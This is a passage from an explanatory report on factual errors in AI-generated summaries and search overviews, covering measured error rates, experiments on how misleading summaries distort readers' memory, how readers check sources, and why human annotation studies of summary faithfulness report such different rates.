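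| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | A film came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1.4% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported. Together, these labels cover 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine. "Omitted" here means missing from the sources, so these claims are extrinsic hallucinations and some may be true. The "incorrect" claims are mostly intrinsic hallucinations.

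Part of the 11% comes from the way the researchers collected the pages. They couldn't retrieve posts from social media and video sites, and 5,658 of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one such post. If those posts supported all of these claims, which is unlikely, the rate would fall to 5.3%. The temperatures on weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the pages, so correct overviews looked wrong.

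The model may also have missed some unsupported claims. Two annotators checked 100 of its labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They upheld all 60 "unsupported" labels, so the model rarely labelled a claim unsupported when the text it was given supported it. But they checked only 40 of the labels that accepted a claim, and such labels cover 89% of all claims. The two labels they disagreed with were both too lenient. If 5% of the accepted claims were really unsupported, which a sample of 40 can't rule out, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be over 15%.

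Results also look better per claim than per overview. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, so 58% were unfaithful under the conjunctive rule. With an average of about 13 claims per overview, only about 22% would have been fully supported if errors fell at random, so the errors must cluster in some overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

Claims were supported more often on topics where mistakes are most harmful, with 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of those about politics passing the check. The researchers used trending searches, so more than a third of the overviews were about sport, and the overall rate may not apply to what people look up on an ordinary day.

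### What a wrong summary does to memory

People who read a summary of something they witnessed, such as a meeting, could in principle catch its errors. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how such summaries affect readers' memory, using summaries of a video rather than of news text.

Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. One version had a stop sign at the junction and the other had a yield (give way) sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary that named either the sign they had seen or the other one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. Khusainov's Russian-language report, *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (2026), gives the sample as 328 US adults, after 360 had started and a few had failed an attention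 check.

Among participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. Participants otherwise remembered the video well, averaging 91.4% on the other 11 questions.

The gap of 39 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it includes both the harm done by the error and the help given by the accurate summary, which named the right sign and so reminded people of the answer. If 65% would have chosen correctly without any summary, the accurate one raised that share by about 19 points and the misleading one lowered it by about 20. The test also can't separate people whose memory changed from those who had never noticed the sign and relied on the text.

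Sim and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of participants told it was by AI chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those told it was by a transcriber. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing about the AI did not protect participants at all. The label clearly did not come close to solving the problem, but that conclusion is a little too strong. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

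SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes experiments from 1978 that found the same effect without AI. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of a car accident, then misled some of them about the same two road signs. The misled participants remembered less accurately, especially when they received the false information just before the test. Participants in the new study also took the test straight after reading, so the effect may be weaker after a longer delay.

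The researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves so that the error would be the same for everyone. For a separate part of the study, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the videos. Every summary contained errors, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. These results come from two short animations and one prompt, and describing a video is a different task from summarising an article.

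There is also some evidence from written material. Deccan Herald quotes the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn on experiments in which people read a text and then received a misleading AI summary of it or had a misleading AI chat about it. They remembered less of the true information and were less confident about what they did remember. PsyPost notes that the researchers tested memory immediately, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

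Accurate summaries can help people learn. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on tests of factual knowledge than those who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles. Knowing that AI was involved made no difference. If clear writing also makes false statements easier to remember, it would increase the harm from each error.

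People who read a news summary instead of the article have no memory of the article that could conflict with a mistake in the summary. This makes them less able to notice the mistake than the participants who watched the video.

### Whether readers notice errors and check them

A reader without the source can notice an error only if it contradicts something they already know or another part of the text. Copilot's answer about the pope contradicted itself, naming Francis as the current pope and also giving the date of his death. Most errors are less obvious. When ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, only a reader of the BBC article would have known that the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way.

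Professional journalists also miss errors in AI summaries. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists a case in which the New York Times printed an AI-written summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation, though he had never said the words. Readers normally take quotation marks to mean that the wording is exact, but in the EBU study journalists found significant problems with the quotes in 12% of the answers that contained quotes.

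The assistants' tone makes errors harder to notice. In the EBU study, they refused to answer only 0.5% of the questions, and journalists complained that they filled gaps with explanation where a reporter would have admitted that nobody knew. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that this hadn't happened and that the user might be thinking of "a sci-fi movie". Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, so the answer could have led a reader who was right to believe something false.

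Few people seem to use the source links that should help them check AI answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. They also found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims had support, so the presence of links is not a sign of reliability, though readers who don't click may take it as one.

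Checking a claim through the links can also be slow, because the median overview cites eight pages and the support might be on any of them. Links that open at the relevant passage, as some of Google's do, would make this much easier. Quoted passages helped the crowd workers in the Google DeepMind experiment, but those workers were paid to check.

Another idea is to highlight doubtful passages automatically. None of the experiments on memory tested this, and it would depend on automatic checkers, which still miss many errors and flag many faithful summaries. Readers might learn to ignore the warnings if many were false, and might trust text without a warning more than they should.

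Links and highlighting would not reveal what a summary leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an audit which found that the vast majority of AI Overviews about pregnancy and baby care lacked basic medical safeguards. Selection can also mislead more subtly. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment in which summaries of polarised social media discussions led people to think that opinion was balanced.

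### What would justify trust

According to a BBC survey described in the EBU study, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. This trust is warranted only if readers have good reason to expect a summary to be right or can easily find out when it is wrong. That depends on whether they know the error rate, whether errors are visible, and how much effort it takes to check. These factors can compensate for one another.

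Readers don't need to check if the error rate is low enough for their purpose, but that rate has to apply to the product they are using and the kind of question they are asking. Someone asking the World Cup question or the Myanmar one can infer little from an average of 45%, and even less once the company has replaced the model. The EBU wants developers to publish results regularly for each language and country, and Xu and colleagues want performance targets for each topic and access for independent auditors. At present, outside researchers have to build their own software to take a single measurement.

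Readers also need the rate per summary, since even a low rate per claim can leave an error in many summaries. Such errors may be more acceptable to someone following a celebrity story than to someone who wants to know about the law. In the EBU study, Perplexity wrote that Czechia prohibits surrogacy, but Czech law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

A higher error rate is tolerable if the errors are easy to see. Developers could make errors easier to see without making their models more accurate. They could design overviews to include both versions when the cited pages disagree, as they did for 1.4% of the claims in AI Overviews, and design assistants to tell readers when no page has the answer. A general label that AI wrote the text helps readers much less, because it doesn't show which sentences are wrong.

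Checking every claim is rarely worthwhile, because reading eight sources takes longer than reading one good article. Spot checks don't help much either, since a reader who checks four of 13 claims at random will find a single wrong one only 31% of the time. It makes more sense for readers to check the claim that matters to them. Someone who wants to know whether surrogacy is legal in Czechia can look up that claim and ignore the other 12, as long as the link leads to a page that deals with it.

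## Why the studies report different error rates

Error rates differ widely between annotation studies, even for the same system on the same dataset. On CNN/Daily Mail, Huang and colleagues counted 2 hallucinations in 150 BART summaries, and the experts recruited by Fabbri and colleagues gave BART 4.94 out of 5 for faithfulness, but Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 23.8% of its summaries. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found that 73.1% of BertS2S's summaries were unfaithful, compared with 83.7% in the study by Pagnoni and colleagues.

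The studies may report different error rates because they used different articles, collected different summaries of them, gave raters different instructions, or calculated the rate from raters' judgements in different ways.

### BART on CNN/Daily Mail

Chance can't explain the gap between PolyTope and FRANK. PolyTope found two hallucinations in 150 summaries, so at most 1.3% of the summaries were affected. With a sample of that size, the true rate by PolyTope's definition is unlikely to exceed 5%. All three studies drew articles from the same dataset, so the choice of articles probably matters little.

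Differences between the summaries are a more plausible cause. Huang and colleagues ran BART themselves, while FRANK uses outputs from the SummEval collection. But the same gap appears for three other systems, for which Huang's team used existing public outputs. The PolyTope column in the table gives an upper limit on the share of unfaithful summaries, because one summary can contain several hallucinations.

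| System | PolyTope: hallucinations per 100 summaries | FRANK: unfaithful summaries | SummEval: faithfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 50.0 | 62.6% | 4.25 |
| Pointer-generator (with coverage in PolyTope) | 10.7 | 26.5% | 4.65 |
| BertSumExtAbs | 4.7 | 27.2% | – |
| BART | 1.3 | 23.8% | 4.94 |

FRANK's rate is at least 12 percentage points higher for every system, which suggests a difference in method. The rankings are more consistent, with BART first and Bottom-Up last in all three studies.

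Much of the gap comes from differences in what the studies count as an error. A third of BART's errors in FRANK were coreference errors, and others were grammatical. In SummEval, an unexplained pronoun would probably lower the coherence score instead, and PolyTope has no category for it. Only about 48% of the error labels that FRANK's workers gave BART were for a wrong predicate, entity or circumstance, or for material from outside the article. Counting only these would reduce BART's error rate from 23.8% to roughly 11%. PolyTope also counts material from outside the article as an error only if it is false. If all the outside material that FRANK's workers marked in BART's summaries were true, the rate would fall to about 8%.

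Differences between raters could explain some of the rest. Suppose each of FRANK's three workers independently rejected 10% of faithful sentences by mistake. At least two of them would reject the same faithful sentence 2.8% of the time, so 8% of faithful three-sentence summaries would count as unfaithful. PolyTope's linguists probably missed some errors too, since only one of them annotated each summary, but they would have had to miss about five in six to reduce a rate of 8% to 1.3%. The evidence therefore suggests that the largest single cause is how the studies define an error, and that mistakes by both groups of raters add to the difference.

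SummEval's average score of 4.94 out of 5 for BART conflicts less with FRANK than it seems to, because an average score can't be converted into an error rate. The three experts deducted about 18 points in total from 100 BART summaries, so as many as 18 summaries could each have lost a point from one expert.

Comparing the labels given to the same summaries is a more direct check. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* reports only two summaries with conflicting labels in FRANK and SummEval. It doesn't give the number of summaries that the two datasets share, so the low count could reflect close agreement or a small overlap.

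Written definitions also don't always match what raters did. One reference summary in PolyTope dated an event to "Wednesday" where the article said April 1. Huang and colleagues report that the summary lost points for requiring outside knowledge, although a correct weekday would not be an extrinsic error by their own definition.

### BertS2S on XSum

The difference for BertS2S is easier to explain, because Pagnoni and colleagues took their XSum summaries from the study by Maynez and colleagues. Both studies also count added information as an error even when it is true. FRANK, the error scheme Pagnoni and colleagues used, also counts meaningless sentences, but these made up only 3% of BertS2S's errors.

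FRANK's published error rates appear to cover 98 of the 500 articles in the earlier study. A random sample of 98 would usually have an error rate within about eight points of the rate for all 500, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 10.6 points.

The studies use different voting rules. FRANK counted a sentence as containing an error if at least two of three workers found one, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted a word only if all three annotators marked it. The stricter rule misses more real errors.

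The 2020 annotations can be used to estimate the effect of the voting rule. At least one annotator marked something in 93% of the machine summaries, and all three marked at least one word in common in 77%. If the annotators made no false marks and every unfaithful summary was equally easy to spot, each annotator caught about 94% of the unfaithful summaries, and a majority vote would have given an error rate of about 92%. FRANK's average for the same four systems is also 92%. The match is partly luck, since annotators do make false marks, but it suggests that the voting rule can explain the whole gap.

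*SummaC* is further evidence that the counting rule affects the reported error rate. It converts the 2020 annotations into yes/no labels and counts about 90% of the 2,500 summaries as unfaithful, compared with 77% under the original rule, probably because it doesn't require the annotators to be unanimous.

Labels for individual summaries can differ even when the overall error rates are similar. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* used *SummaC*'s version of these labels and found 98 summaries that FRANK labelled differently. The researchers settled these cases by reading the summaries themselves. The mix of error types also looked very different in the two datasets, partly because FRANK's types are hard to convert into intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

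### How units and votes change a rate

Studies that judge sentences and studies that judge whole summaries can report very different error rates for the same text. If 12% of sentences contain an error, and errors occur independently, about 32% of three-sentence summaries and 64% of eight-sentence summaries contain at least one.

Comparisons between datasets depend on whether errors are counted per summary or per sentence. FRANK's annotators found factual errors in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which average just over three sentences, and in 92% of the one-sentence XSum summaries. If errors occur independently across sentences, about 16% of the CNN/Daily Mail sentences contain one. XSum's error rate is then about twice CNN/Daily Mail's per summary, but more than five times as high per sentence.

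The rule for combining raters' votes also affects the reported error rate, because a rule that catches more errors also wrongly flags more faithful sentences. The next table uses a hypothetical case in which 12% of sentences contain an error, and each rater catches 80% of the errors but wrongly rejects 5% of faithful sentences.

| Rule for calling a sentence unfaithful | Sentences recorded as unfaithful | Three-sentence summaries recorded as unfaithful |
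|---|---|---|
| True rate | 12% | 32% |
| One rater decides | 14% | 36% |
| Any of three raters | 24% | 57% |
| At least two of three | 11% | 30% |
| All three | 6% | 17% |

The reported rate for the same summaries could range from 17% to 57%. The majority rule comes closest to the true rate here because its missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out.

False alarms distort the measured error rate more when a system makes fewer errors. If only 1% of sentences contained an error, a majority vote among raters would flag about 1.6%, and over 40% of the flagged errors would be false alarms. The share of three-sentence summaries containing an error would appear to be 5% instead of 3%. An error rate of a few per cent, as measured by human raters for a recent language model, may therefore depend as much on the raters as on the model.

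Researchers can get very different error rates from the same annotations, depending on which errors they count. *SummaC* labels 93% of the PolyTope summaries unfaithful, while *QAFactEval*, which ignores omissions and additions, labels only 13% unfaithful.

### Ratings, rankings and the number of raters

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested how the design of a study affects its results. They took 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with its reference summary and summaries from four systems, including BART and the pointer-generator. Crowd workers judged the summaries for coherence and, separately, for repetition. For each quality, one set of workers rated each summary from 1 to 7 and another ranked the five summaries of each article from best to worst. Each of these four tasks had 60 workers in groups of three, and each group judged all the summaries of five articles.

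| Quality | Method | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation between halves of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking worked better than rating for coherence but worse for repetition. Most summaries contained no repetition, so workers who had to rank them without ties were often choosing arbitrarily. The same problem could arise if workers had to rank summaries for faithfulness when nearly all were faithful.

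The last column gives the correlation between the systems' average scores in two halves of the study that had no workers or articles in common. These correlations are very high even though workers often disagreed about individual summaries. A study can therefore rank systems reliably even when its labels for individual summaries are too noisy for testing automatic checkers.

The total number of raters also matters. Common significance tests treat every judgement as independent, but a person who likes one system's style will favour it repeatedly. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all systems were equally good, with 100 articles and three judgements per summary. At the usual 5% threshold, a test should find a false difference in 5% of such studies, but it did so in about 40% with three raters in total and about 8% with 60.

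Researchers can avoid the problem by using a statistical model that accounts for each rater's habits, or by averaging the judgements within each separate group of raters before running the test. Only 26 of the 95 human evaluations that Steen and Markert surveyed gave enough detail to show who judged what.

Huang and colleagues used t-tests with only three raters, and Maynez and colleagues used analysis of variance. Both tests assume independent observations. The largest differences they reported would probably remain significant under a better test, but smaller ones might not. The simulations use ratings of coherence and repetition, so the risk may be lower for faithfulness, where personal taste should matter less.

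The best design also depends on the study's purpose. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of judgements, comparisons between systems are more reliable when each summary gets one judgement and the study covers more articles. A second judgement of the same summary gives little information about how the system handles other articles. But a dataset for testing checkers needs several judgements per summary, because a wrong label causes a correct checker to be marked wrong.

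### Judging long summaries in smaller pieces

Raters who give a long summary a single score must weigh many statements at once. *LongEval* compared such scores with yes/no judgements of whether individual clauses were faithful. It averaged these judgements to get the faithful share of each summary. It used 120 summaries of science fiction stories (from the SQuALITY dataset) and biomedical papers (from PubMed), with three raters for each judgement. The table gives the standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

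| Summaries | One score for the whole summary | Average of clause judgements |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Rating whole summaries and rating individual clauses ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause ratings gave more precise scores. This may be because averaging cancels out random mistakes, rather than because people judge clauses more accurately. If a rater misjudges 10% of the clauses in a 25-clause summary at random, the score will vary by only about six points. The two methods also used different raters in the SQuALITY comparison, because the scores for whole summaries came from an earlier study.

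Raters can save time by judging only some of the clauses. When they judged a random half, the summaries ranked nearly the same as under full annotation (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), although the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. This method works for average scores but not for the conjunctive rule, which counts a summary as faithful only if every clause is faithful. If a summary contains one unfaithful clause, a random half will miss it 50% of the time.

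*LongEval* also tested whether highlighting relevant passages in the source helps raters find planted errors. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them. Highlights sped up the first few judgements, but raters soon knew the document well enough not to need them.

A study can average over the parts of a summary or apply the conjunctive rule, under which a single error makes the whole summary unfaithful. The choice matters less for news summaries, because an XSum summary contains only two or three clauses. In a longer summary, one error barely changes the average, but the conjunctive rule still counts the whole summary as unfaithful.

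Other researchers could recalculate the rates under a common rule if they had the raw judgements. But *LongEval* surveyed 44 papers with human evaluations of long summaries and found that only two had released their raw judgements.

### The main studies side by side

The table covers the main studies that produced an error rate or a faithfulness score.

| Study | Material | Unit | Raters | Voting rule | True additions | Headline result |
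|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | 200 CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Summary | The researchers | Unclear | Unclear | 30% unfaithful |
| Fabbri and colleagues (SummEval) | 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles | Summary, scored 1 to 5 | Three experts | Average, after a second round | Ambiguous instructions | BART: 4.94 out of 5 |
| Huang and colleagues (PolyTope) | 150 CNN/Daily Mail articles | Span | One linguist per summary, with cross-checks | None | Not errors by definition | BART: 2 hallucinations in 150 summaries |
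| Maynez and colleagues | 500 XSum articles | Span | Three trained annotators | All three mark the same word | Errors, but checked separately for truth | BertS2S: 73.1% unfaithful |
| Pagnoni and colleagues (FRANK) | 250 articles from each dataset | Sentence | Three crowd workers | At least two of three | Errors | BART on CNN/Daily Mail: 23.8% unfaithful; BertS2S on XSum: 83.7% |
| *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* | 100 articles from each dataset | Summary, yes or no | Three crowd workers | Average | Unclear | Instruct Davinci, given only an instruction: 1% unfaithful on CNN/Daily Mail, 3% on XSum |
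| *FaithBench* | 75 passages chosen for difficulty | Span | Two or three annotators, mostly experts | Worst label from any annotator | Can be labelled "benign" | 57% with an unwanted hallucination |
| *News Integrity in AI Assistants* | 2,709 answers about news | Answer, on five criteria | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | Unclear | Can pass on accuracy but fail on sourcing | 45% with a significant issue |
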